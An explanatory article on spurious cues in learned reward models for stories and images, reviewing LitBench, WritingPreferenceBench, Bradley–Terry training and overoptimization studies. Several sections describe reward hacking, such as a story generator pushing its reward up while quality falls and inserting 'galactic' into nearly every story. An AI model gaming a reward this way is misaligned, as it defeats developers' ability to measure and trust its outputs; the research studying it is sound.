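# Spurious cues in learned rewards for images and creative writing

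## How a learned taste model picks up a spurious cue

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human judgements to score texts or images by how highly people would rate them. Developers use reward models for stories, poems and pictures because a program cannot check whether a story is good the way it can check a sum or run a piece of code, and asking readers about every draft would cost too much. The model often learns something simpler than the quality the raters had in mind. If longer stories won more votes, or pictures with stronger colours won more clicks, a model can predict many of those votes or clicks by scoring length or colour. Such a feature is called a spurious cue because it goes along with high ratings in the training data but does not make the work better by the raters' own considered standard.

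### Ratings and their uses

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair has two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the one a person preferred.

The easiest labels to collect are votes that people have already cast. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and vote on each other's work. Fein and colleagues kept stories with at least ten upvotes. They paired two stories only if their vote counts differed by at least 25% and the winner was posted later, so that the winner's lead could not be due to more time on display. The longer story had won 65.25% of the pairs, so they also balanced the lengths, which left 43,827 pairs for training. They acknowledge that votes reflect more than how much people enjoyed a story. Some people vote for personal or social reasons, and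 Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

Commissioned comparisons, usually paid for, cost more and allow more control. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) trained an image preference model, a reward model for generated images, on 1.17 million comparisons. Some were choices that users of the image generator Midjourney had made for themselves. For the rest, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair on its looks, fit to the prompt and overall coherence. To qualify, annotators had to match the judgements of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

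Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, relied on expert writers instead. Their corpus holds 1,282 paragraphs by language models, each paired with an expert's edited version, and quality scores from 1 to 10 for both versions. The edited version counts as the better one, so each pair also provides a preference.

Developers use scores from these models in two ways. The first is to rank outputs. In best-of-n sampling, a generator produces several outputs and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Fein and colleagues had language models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowd workers to choose between the stories their reward model scored highest and lowest. The workers chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%, a small margin given that these were the extremes of 64 stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues used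 a reward model to rank candidate revisions of a paragraph. Experienced writers agreed with its ranking in 66% of cases, and in 72.2% of cases where the scores differed by more than a point.

The other use is to train the generator. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the generator produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more probable. This cycle repeats many times. A flaw in the score can do much more damage in training than in ranking, because training changes what the generator produces, rather than only selecting among outputs it would have produced anyway.

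### The Bradley–Terry model

A choice between two stories is not yet a score for either. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the derivation. Each item has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and the probability that a judge picks A over B is A's share of the two strengths:

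P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Writing each strength as e^r lets the score r take any value, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by the strength of A then gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference matters. Adding ten points to every score leaves each prediction as it was.

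A reward model for text is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. During training it scores both members of a preference pair, and the loss for that pair is

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen item scores much higher than the rejected one, and grows large when it scores lower. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss. Ma and colleagues give each image a mean score and a spread instead of a single value, so that doubtful labels distort the ranking less. Neither version of the loss has a term for plot, imagery or composition, so the network can lower it by using any feature that separates chosen items from rejected ones.

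### Seventy pairs in a hundred

Suppose that readers compare 100 pairs of stories and the longer story wins 70 of them. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Take a rule that sees only length and always gives the longer story an advantage of a points. It picks the right winner 70% of the time, whatever the size of a. To find the size that fits best, note that the loss is −ln σ(a) in the 70 pairs where the longer story won and −ln(1 − σ(a)) in the 30 where it lost. The average is

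−0.7 ln σ(a) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(a))

and this is smallest when σ(a) = 0.7, where the predicted share of wins equals the observed one. Solving for a gives ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85.

With no advantage for length, the average loss is 0.693, the same as for a coin toss. An advantage of 0.85 lowers it to 0.611, but an advantage of 3 would raise it to 0.949, because the rule would then be confidently wrong about 30 pairs. The model therefore lowers its loss by using length, and the share of pairs that fit the rule determines how much weight length gets. A hundred thousand pairs with the same 70% share would lead to the same 0.85, only with more precision. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make this point more generally in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, where they explain that more data reduces the error from having too few examples but does not remove a spurious association in the labels.

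Perhaps the readers actually liked well-built plots, and writers who plot carefully also tend to write more. A model that measured plot perfectly would then gain nothing from using length as well. But plot is harder to measure than length, and a network that measures plot only roughly can still lower its loss by adding a bonus for length.

Training a generator requires the rule to score single stories. If the longer story in every pair has 200 extra words and wins 70% of the time, the simplest score that fits the data awards 0.85 points per 200 words, because a lead of 0.85 points corresponds to a 70% win rate. A story of 2,000 words then leads one of 400 words by 6.8 points, for a predicted win rate of 99.9%. No reader ever judged such a pair, and the prediction comes from extending a straight line. Each further 200 words raises the score by the same amount, whether or not anything happens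 in them and whether the story has 400 words or 10,000. Best-of-n sampling with this score would pick the longest draft, and training with it makes the drafts longer each round.

A generator is reward hacking when it raises its reward score without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. This doesn't require intent, because the optimiser moves the generator towards outputs that score higher.

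Developers usually penalize the generator for moving away from the model it started as. The standard training objective, as Wang and colleagues give it, is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. In the optimal solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use in their analysis in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward. Applied to the length score with β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a given 600-word story against a given 400-word one by about 2.3. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 4,800. A large β keeps the stories from growing very far, but it also holds back improvements in the writing, and training still favours longer stories at every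 value of β.

### Spurious cue or popular taste

Whether length is a spurious cue in such data is a causal question, and a count of 70 in 100 cannot answer it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, supplied a definition that researchers later applied to reward models. Let Z be the suspect feature, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been with Z at the value z and all else unchanged. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

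f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for any two values z and z′. Wang and colleagues use length as their example: a reward model without length bias gives a response the same score at any length, other things being equal. That is a condition on the model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) states the matching condition on the feature, defining spurious factors as ones that "do not causally influence the true reward". For creative work the true reward is the raters' considered standard, and a feature is spurious if changing it alone would not make the work better by that standard.

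Longer stories may get more votes partly because they have room for things readers like, such as a second character or a slower ending. Veitch and colleagues describe a similar case in product reviews, where enthusiastic customers write longer reviews and the added detail makes those reviews more helpful. Cutting such a text makes it worse, so the shortened version should score lower.

Alternatively, length and quality may be confounded by a common cause, such as a practised writer who writes both more and better. Selection, the way a dataset was put together, can also create a link. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, a collection admits only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, so horror appears to go with high ratings. Links produced by confounding or selection disappear when someone changes only the feature.

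The hardest case is when the spurious feature directly influences the raters, which Wang and colleagues represent in their causal diagram as an arrow from the feature to the human label. For example, a hurried rater might choose the longer story because it looks like more work. Length causes that choice, but the same rater might see no merit in the extra pages after reading both stories carefully. Somebody then has to decide whether the reward model should follow the rater's quick choice or their considered standard. Veitch and colleagues accept that whether a dependence counts as spurious is a "problem-specific judgement".

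A spurious cue can be very close to a real preference, as with colour saturation. *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* reviews studies in which Western adults preferred more saturated colours, provided they were not "too vivid", and in which people liked slightly more colourful versions of digital images better than the originals. A reward model that gives higher scores for moderate saturation matches this preference. If the scores keep rising past the point where people stop enjoying the colour, saturation has become a spurious cue.

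A related experiment is harder to interpret. In *Original art paintings are chosen over their “color-rotated” versions*, viewers chose between a painting and a copy with altered colour contrast, and they tended to pick whichever had the higher contrast, original or not. The experimenters remark that, at face value, this would mean that raising the contrast improves on the painter's work, but they are reluctant to conclude that. They tested changes of up to 45% and speculated that larger ones would start to look unnatural.

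### Three tests

Three questions help to tell a cue from a taste:

1. Do people still prefer the item when only the cue changes? (the single-change test)
2. Does the preference hold across prompts and genres? (the transfer test)
3. Does quality rise when a generator pushes the score up? (the pressure test)

The single-change test needs a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one text or image that differ, as far as possible, in a single chosen attribute. For images, making a pair can be as easy as adjusting the contrast. For prose it is difficult, and Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily produce the 50-word counterpart of a 100-word response. If the reward model scores the two versions differently but people are indifferent between them, the model has learned a spurious cue. Such pairs can also be used as training data to make the cue useless for predicting the label.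 The test exposes cues that come from confounding and selection, but not those that come from people's snap judgements, because people then respond to the cue too, as viewers did to contrast alone in the painting experiment.

The reasoning behind the transfer test also comes from Veitch and colleagues. Causal relations should stay the same from one setting to another, while links due to confounding or selection can shift, for instance when books are rare in the training data and common in later use. If length has an advantage because one forum's best writers tend to write long, that advantage should fade elsewhere. Failing this test is only a warning, because real tastes also vary between settings. Readers who enjoy a long fantasy tale may want a joke to be short, and a reward model that gives both the same bonus for length would misjudge their taste.

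The classic evidence for the pressure test is an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting new human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this large model, then optimised a generator against the smaller models' scores. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Under best-of-n sampling, the large model's score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the strength of the brake above). The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), after which more optimisation makes the output worse.

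In these runs, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the quality available at a given distance from the starting model. More comparisons did help. The labels came directly from the judge that defined quality, so more data could correct much of the error, and the result need not contradict Wang and colleagues. The experiment establishes the shape of the curve, but its prompts were general instructions and its judge was itself a model, so it does not show how soon a story or image generator would reach the peak.

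Lamparth and colleagues proved that checking a repaired reward model on a fixed set of examples cannot, in general, replace the pressure test. No measure computed on a fixed set can distinguish a repair that removed a bias from one that moved the problem to another feature, even if the true quality of every example is known. The evidence has to come from the outputs of generators optimised on the score. In their demonstration, they penalised length while training a chat model. Average answers shrank from 204 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. They also surveyed 30 published works on such repairs, and none reported enough to rule out a shift of this kind.

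### What reward models memorise

The length rule in the invented example is wrong about 30 pairs. A network with millions of adjustable weights can memorize those 30, reach 100% accuracy on its training data, and still score every new story by length. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova looked for this pattern in real preferences in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (July 2026).

The researchers used two collections of conversations with chatbots, in which the person who wrote the prompt also judged the answers. PRISM yielded 57,900 preference pairs, with answers from 21 language models. An English-language part of COMMUNITY yielded 137,000 pairs, with all the answers from one model. The researchers trained the same reward model separately on 25 different subsets of each collection. Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was held out of the other 5. They kept each user's pairs together so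 that a user's habits could not leak from the training data into the held-out data.

This design lets them measure counterfactual memorisation. For a given pair it is

(average probability of the human's choice when the pair is in the training data) − (average probability of the human's choice when the pair is held out)

A pair with 0.95 in training and 0.90 when held out has a value of 0.05, so training on it made little difference. A pair with 0.95 and 0.30 has a value of 0.65. The model gets this second pair right only because it was trained on it, and its general rule favors the wrong answer.

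Most pairs needed little memorisation. To find out what distinguished the others, Verhoeven and colleagues described each answer by 84 features, including length, politeness and emotional tone, added the datasets' information about users and models, and fitted another model to predict how strongly each pair was memorised. Length and complexity mattered more for held-out pairs than for training pairs. The reward models tended to get a pair right without having seen it when the longer or more complex answer had won, but had to memorise the result when that answer had lost. Likewise, in a separate analysis of PRISM, the winners in the most strongly memorised pairs were brief, sometimes a single word. The models also generalised easily to pairs in which the user preferred an answer that did what they asked, but had to memorise those in which the user preferred a refusal. On unseen pairs, the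 models thus relied on simple differences between the two answers.

Some of what the models memorised had little to do with preference. In PRISM, the strongest influence was which language model had written the answer. In COMMUNITY, the models picked up traces of a group of users who had nearly all joined in a second wave of recruitment. Much of the memorising was also on pairs where the user's preference was strong, although memory would have been more useful for close calls.

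Accuracy on held-out pairs was 63% for PRISM and 69% for COMMUNITY. The researchers trained for longer than was best to bring out memorisation, and a single pass through the data gave 65% and 72%. These accuracies are consistent with a model that relies a good deal on length, but they don't prove it, since a model with a rough sense of quality could be just as accurate.

The study has limits that its authors acknowledge. It reports associations and is not a single-change test, because nobody lengthened an answer and scored it again. Each held-out figure comes from only five training runs. The main reward model was small, at one billion parameters, though a scaled-down repeat with three billion led to the same conclusions. The data are also from chat, not fiction. A person who asks a chatbot a question may prefer the longer answer because it contains more information, which matters much less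 to someone reading a story.

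## Story length in reward models trained on Reddit votes

Fein and colleagues noticed a length cue in their data for LitBench, the collection of Reddit stories described above. They removed the cue, but also trained a model on data that still had it. They first published this work in July 2025, and a revised version appeared at a conference in March 2026.

### From votes to preference pairs

Both stories in a LitBench pair answer the same prompt. This removes the advantage of popular prompts, which draw more readers and can therefore bring a mediocre story more votes than a fine one elsewhere. Fein and colleagues dropped stories of fewer than 50 words, which they considered too short to represent the genre, and stories of more than 2,048 tokens. The training stories date from before 2023 and the 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards, so the two sets do not overlap.

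The minimum of ten upvotes reduces noise, since a single voter can decide the order of two stories with three votes each. The 25% gap also reduces noise. It is a share of the winner's count, so a story with 10 votes can lose only to one with at least 14. A 14-to-10 split is still weak evidence, because 24 voters choosing at random would produce a split at least that uneven 54% of the time. With 240 voters, a split of 140 to 100 or more uneven would occur about 1% of the time, though the percentage gap is the same. Many of the losing stories in LitBench have close to ten votes, so the label is dependable only where the winner has far more.

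The third rule requires the winner to be the later story, so that an earlier story can't win merely because readers had more time to vote for it. Fein and colleagues took this rule from Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues' Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023), which contains 385,000 pairs of answers from 18 other Reddit forums.

The rule does not make the votes independent. Reddit displays the scores and puts well-rated comments near the top, so early votes attract later ones. In an online exchange with a user, *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, the Stanford dataset's makers cited an estimate that this herding effect can be as large as 25% to 32%. They argued that a later comment that wins must have overcome the earlier comment's advantage, so the direction of the preference is sound, but they accepted that early voters have more influence. They also recommended a wider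 gap between the scores. A model they trained only on pairs in which the winner had more than twice the loser's score did better on all the test data, despite having fewer examples. LitBench accepts pairs with a score ratio of 4 to 3.

LitBench's labels thus come from the votes of whoever happened to read the stories, although *UniCreative* (2026), which presents a method for training models to write stories, wrongly attributes them to expert annotators.

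### The length cue and its removal

Longer stories won 65.25% of the pairs that passed these rules. The time rule may have contributed to this share, along with readers' tastes. A long story takes longer to write, so it will often appear later, and the rule keeps only the pairs in which the later story won. Suppose the longer story is the later one in 65% of all pairs and length has no effect on votes. Then the longer story will have won 65% of the pairs that pass the time rule. Fein and colleagues give the share only after applying the rule, so their figures do not show how much of the cue arose this way.

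They removed the cue with a histogram of length differences:

1. Subtract the loser's length from the winner's. A 700-word story that beat a 500-word one gives +200, and the reverse result gives −200.
2. Divide the range of differences into 100 intervals, or buckets, and count the pairs in each.
3. Compare the buckets on either side of zero. If 900 pairs have a winner that is 200 to 220 words longer and 500 have a winner that is 200 to 220 words shorter (invented numbers), discard 400 of the 900.
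4. Continue until the histogram is symmetric.

If the longer story won 65.25% of pairs at every gap size, this would keep, from every 100 pairs, the 34.75 that the shorter story won and an equal number that the longer story won, or 69.5 in total.

In a symmetric histogram, every length gap is matched by an equal and opposite one, so a reward model that used only length would do best to give exactly zero points per word. Equalising only the totals of longer and shorter winners would not guarantee this. If the longer winners were 500 words longer than the losing stories and the shorter winners were only 50 words shorter, a reward model could still lower its loss by giving points for each extra word.

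To check these choices, Fein and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry models on less carefully selected pairs and tested them on the length-balanced test set. A model trained on 395,000 pairs selected without regard to posting time levelled off at about 65% accuracy. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs that followed the time rule but had no length balancing, reached about 70% and strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. The same model trained on LitBench's 43,827 pairs did better than both. The larger sets differed from LitBench in more than one way. The set of 1.03 million pairs, for example, apparently also lacked the ten-vote minimum, so the whole improvement cannot be attributed to length balancing.

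An overall accuracy of 70% can also hide a strong preference for length. For example, suppose a model correctly judges 90% of the pairs that the longer story won, but only 50% of the pairs that the shorter story won. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would score 70% and also pick the longer story 70% of the time. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of pairs would reveal this preference.

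### How well the trained models did

Accuracy rose to 78% with the balanced data and an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% for guessing. A generative reward model, which reads both stories and names the better one, was almost as accurate. The best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73% without training on the votes, while the weakest small open model scored 58%.

Fein and colleagues also trained generative models to write out their reasoning before choosing, using explanations by GPT-4.1 as examples. Accuracy fell to 72%, and they concluded that explicit reasoning adds noise when judging stories. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) measured how often a model with 4 billion parameters agreed with a judge model trained on LitBench. Agreement was only 64.7% when they taught the model to copy a larger model's reasoning, but 83.2% when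 they instead used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. These figures can't be compared with the 72% because they don't measure agreement with the votes themselves, but they suggest that the problem was imitating another model's explanations rather than reasoning itself.

The study with crowd workers was a harder test, because the stories were new and language models had written them. In the 2026 version, workers chose the reward model's top story 56.4% of the time and its bottom one 43.6% of the time. This slightly revises the 2025 version, which reported a disagreement rate of 40%. Some of the disagreement is among the workers themselves. Between 10 and 13 of them judged each pair, and no single ranking can match all their choices when they differ. A vote total averages out such differences, which makes it easier to predict than one person's choice. Even so, the gap between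 78% and 56.4% is wide. The 2025 version also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories.

Results on other writing benchmarks were worse still. Fein and colleagues tested their best model on five datasets released by Chakrabarty and colleagues, and it scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth. A drop was expected because these datasets consist largely of AI-written text and edited drafts, but a model that had learned to recognize good prose in general should have scored clearly above chance on more than one.

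### What balancing leaves in the data

A reward model can still learn to prefer a particular length even if the histogram of length differences is balanced. Suppose a 500-word story beats a 300-word story in one pair and a 700-word story in another. The differences, +200 and −200, balance, but a score that peaks at 500 words ranks both pairs correctly.

Even if longer and shorter stories win equally often overall, length can still predict the winner within a genre. If the longer story wins 70 of 100 fantasy pairs and 30 of 100 comic pairs, longer and shorter stories each win 100 times in total. A network that reads the stories can tell the genres apart, so it could be right 70% of the time by favouring longer fantasy stories and shorter comic ones. The same applies to prompts, some of which set a length. One LitBench prompt asks for a story of at most 50 words, and another asks writers to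 make the reader cry in two sentences. Some of these differences will reflect real taste, since a joke often works better short. Others could come from a few prolific writers or an unusual set of prompts. One alternative is to match lengths within every pair. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this, WritingPreferenceBench, which uses trained annotators.

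Balancing for length also leaves the other causes of votes in place. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs closely and found that winners often had an unexpected twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. The winner for the 50-word prompt describes a singer who pulls back a velvet curtain and bows to thunderous applause, and turns out to be in the shower. Losing stories were often dry or confusing, or had too many characters. The preference for jokes and twists is real, but a model that learned it from this forum may overrate a clever trick in a sad or quiet story. Fein and colleagues also list posting time and the author's reputation, which are not properties of the writing, among the things that can distort votes. A reward model never receives the author's name, so reputation mostly adds noise to the labels, unless a popular author has a style that the model can recognise.

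For a more systematic analysis, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a text's numerical representation into a small set of features, in this case 32. A language model then described the features in words. A simple linear model using only these features predicted 61.2% of held-out votes. First-person narration that stays with the narrator's own perspective had the largest weight (−0.288) and lowered a story's predicted chances. Extended world-building also lowered them (−0.084). Introspective characters raised them most (0.178), followed by stories that comment on their own telling (0.157) and witty or darkly comic dialogue (0.139).

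Fein and colleagues take these results as evidence that the votes reflect writing quality and not just popularity, but the results are equally good evidence that the votes reflect one forum's habits. First-person narration is not a fault, and a reward model that penalizes it will underrate good first-person stories written for readers outside that forum.

### Length as a real merit

Pruning treats the longer story's entire advantage as bias, although some of it was probably deserved. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which experiments with stories from the same forum, instructs its LLM judge not to prefer a story just because it is shorter, since some prompts call for substantial fiction.

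The cost of overcorrecting can be worked out. Suppose that voters cared only about content, and that longer stories won 65.25% of pairs, at every size of gap, because they usually had better content. To balance the data, pruning must discard 47% of the pairs that the longer story won and none that the shorter story won. Now consider only pairs in which the content is equally good. Voters split these evenly, but after pruning the longer story has won just 35% of those that remain. On the Bradley–Terry scale this is a penalty of

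ln(34.75 / 65.25) ≈ −0.63 points

for being the longer of the two. A reward model that measured content well would learn this penalty and mark good long stories down.

If voters instead gave extra credit for length itself, the same penalty would roughly cancel that credit, as Fein and colleagues intended. Vote counts cannot distinguish the two cases because they are the same in both. Telling them apart would require the single-change test, but LitBench has no counterfactual pairs for it, because each of its pairs consists of two different stories.

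### LitBench in late 2026

Accuracy has barely moved since 2025. Raychev and colleagues trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 LitBench pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of another 1,000. Those 1,000 pairs came from the training release rather than the official test set, so this is not strictly an improvement on 78%. Models built to judge many kinds of text do less well. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six public reward models with LitBench scores between 57.4% and 69.8%. The paper's own best model reached 69.6%, although its training data included LitBench pairs. The 73% for an LLM judge comes from an early 2025 model and is a poor guide to current ones. Many of the labels rest on a few votes, so it is also unclear how much higher any model could score.

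The problem is more serious when developers train a story-writing model on the reward model's score. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used the length-balanced, 8-billion-parameter LitBench model as the only reward for such a writer. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but the writer's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark, graded out of 100 by another language model, peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In a parallel run, a language model looked for flaws that the reward model favoured and listed excessive length among them, though its instructions had given this as a typical example.

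Raychev and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in stories that their 32-billion-parameter judge rated highly. In one setting, 94% of the stories began with the same line. The training did not discourage this, because the judge compared two stories at a time without information about how the others began.

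## Creative writing preferences with errors and length controlled

Fein and colleagues balanced length across a whole dataset. Another way to remove a cue is to select pairs whose two texts hardly differ in it, so that it cannot decide any single comparison. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Beyond Correctness* with grammatical errors, factual errors and length all at once. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, uses 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs to test whether reward models can still find the better text when the two differ only in creativity, style and emotional effect.

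### Building WritingPreferenceBench

Two writing teachers sketched tasks in 51 categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the sketches into full prompts, and the teachers checked the results. The categories form eight genres: fiction, poetry, scripts, role-playing, humour, non-fiction, promotional writing and functional documents. The last genre includes meeting minutes and product manuals, which are not usually considered creative writing. Twenty language models answered each prompt five times, so every text in the benchmark is machine-written.

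An automated screen discarded about 15% of the answers for grammar errors that hindered understanding, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt. Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest after eight hours of training. A score of 3 meant creative and fit to publish, 2 meant competent but predictable, 1 meant formulaic, and 0 meant off topic or fundamentally flawed. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and a check found no confounding factor such as a large difference in length. The preferred English texts average 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6, so few of these pairs are close in quality.

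### Near-chance accuracy

Ying and colleagues tested 14 LLM judges and seven reward models. Four of the reward models output only a score, while the other three, from the RM-R1 family, write out their reasoning before they choose.

| Reward model | Output | English accuracy (%) | Chinese accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | score only | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | score only | 62.6 | 55.6 |
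| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | score only | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | score only | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | reasoning, then choice | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | reasoning, then choice | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | reasoning, then choice | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The score-only models average 52.7% accuracy and the LLM judges 53.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, a general benchmark that emphasises safety, facts and following instructions. Ying and colleagues conclude from this contrast that current training mostly teaches reward models to detect objective errors, not to recognise good writing.

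The contrast does not establish that conclusion, because RewardBench differs from their benchmark in its prompts, texts and labels as well as in its errors. They did not run a direct test, which would put the discarded 15% back and check whether the same models did better on the same prompts. Moreover, AceMath is a reward model for mathematics. The low scores also do not show that a single number cannot represent taste, since a score-only model that Fein and colleagues trained on story votes reached 78% on LitBench. The results support a narrower conclusion, that reward models trained for general use transfer poorly to creative writing.

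The averages also hide real differences between models. A model that guessed on 1,200 pairs would usually score within three points of 50%, so RM-Mistral's 62.6% is well above chance, as is the 68.7% scored by Doubao-1.5-Pro, the best LLM judge in English. OpenAI's o3-high scored 42.0% in Chinese, which is too low to be guessing, so something led it to favor the text that the annotators had rejected.

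One row of the table is probably a copying error. AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have the same English score in seven of the eight genres, and the same average and standard deviation. Two such different models would not match this closely by chance. Dropping one of the rows moves the score-only average from 52.7% to 53.5%, so the main finding still holds. The claim that larger reward models do no better is weaker, because much of the evidence for it is Skywork-Gemma's English score.

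### Length and flaws that remained

Word counts in the paper's appendix undermine the claim that the pairs are matched for length. English winners average 1,450 words and losers 840, so a winner is on average 610 words longer than the loser it is paired with. The medians are closer, at 961 and 792, because a minority of very long winners accounts for much of the gap. Chinese winners average 1,874 words and losers 1,458. Ying and colleagues take the wide spread among the winners as a sign that creative work varies in length, but length was still not controlled.

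They do not report how often the longer text won, which is the accuracy a rule that always picks the longer text would get. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of RM-Mistral's 62.6% is due to length. If longer texts did win more often, the weakest models' results may be more striking, because any of those models that favoured length would have benefited from the remaining cue and still scored barely above chance.

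Some objective flaws probably remained too. Annotators were told to consider grammar and whether a text followed its prompt, and a score of 1 could mean awkward wording or even text in the wrong language. The losing Chinese texts average 1.1. The automated screen probably caught the worst cases, but the scores still reflect both taste and correctness.

Selecting matched pairs removes only the differences that someone measures, and only down to the tolerance they allow. For example, a rule that lets one text be up to twice as long as the other would keep a 1,900-word winner with a 1,000-word loser. If the longer text wins most of the uneven pairs, or loses most of them, length still predicts the winner.

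### Eleven pairs of poems

Ying and colleagues describe accuracy as highly unstable across genres, with scores from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both extremes, 2 of 11 pairs and 9 of 11, come from Chinese poetry, where nearly every score is a multiple of one eleventh. The reward models' Chinese scores fit genres of 120, 105, 47, 184, 109, 11, 11 and 13 pairs, which total 600. The paper's statement that every category has at least 20 pairs in each language cannot be right, since 51 categories would then need at least 1,020 Chinese pairs.

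With 11 pairs, random guessing would get two or fewer right, or nine or more, about 6.5% of the time. The paper has 42 scores for Chinese poetry and scripts, so we would expect about three to be that extreme by chance, and four are. In Chinese, the four score-only models also vary between genres no more than chance would produce. Random guessing on all 600 Chinese pairs would give genre scores with a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the paper's figures for these models run from 8.2 to 11.3.

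The larger genres provide better evidence of instability in the LLM judges. All 14 judges scored below 50% on Chinese promotional writing and above 50% on Chinese fiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.9% and 80.2%, on what appear to be 118 and 172 pairs, and a gap that large on that many pairs is not due to chance. In English, by contrast, 12 of the 14 did better on promotional writing than on fiction. Judges from several companies therefore made the same kind of mistake in one language but not in the other. They may all favor a feature that Chinese readers dislike in advertisements, or the seven Chinese annotators may have applied a different standard from the four English ones.

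### The 81.8% for models that reason

The paper's most prominent positive claim is that generative reward models that reason before choosing reach 81.8% accuracy, and that judging creative work may require such reasoning. Only one model scored that high, and in only one language. The other two models of this type scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and RM-Mistral scored 62.6% without writing any reasoning. Ying and colleagues also found no link between reasoning ability and accuracy among the LLM judges.

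The 81.8% figure is doubtful. The model's score on English scripts is 85.9%, but the other models' scores imply about 23 pairs in that genre, and no whole number out of 23 gives 85.9%. In their discussion, Ying and colleagues put the best reward model tested in both languages at 62.5%, which contradicts their table. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.8% for the same model on the benchmark. It reports 57.4% for the smaller DeepSeek-based model, close to the original 56.8%, so a general difference in method is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points.

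The order of the texts is one possible explanation for the high score. A model that reads two texts together may favour the first or the second regardless of quality, which would raise its accuracy if the winning text was often in that position. Xu and colleagues found that reversing the order changed this model's accuracy by 11.9 points on an instruction-following benchmark. Ying and colleagues do not mention reversing or shuffling the order, but there is no direct evidence that the order caused the high score.

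The order in which stories are shown certainly matters for some LLM judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* reports tests of newer judges on 263 of the pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Reversing the order changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 79% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's on 62% and Kimi-K2.6's on 11%. Accuracy ranged from 51% for GPT-4o-mini to 64% for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on, and GPT-5.2 scored 53%. A list of criteria raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by about five points but hardly changed that of the other judges.

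A verdict that reverses when the two pieces swap positions counts as half right, so it pulls accuracy towards 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58% overall. If all its verdicts were valid, it must have been right on about 72% of the pairs where it chose the same piece both times, compared with about 57% for Kimi-K2.6. Position is a spurious cue, and its effect on the verdicts hid a fair amount of sound judgement.

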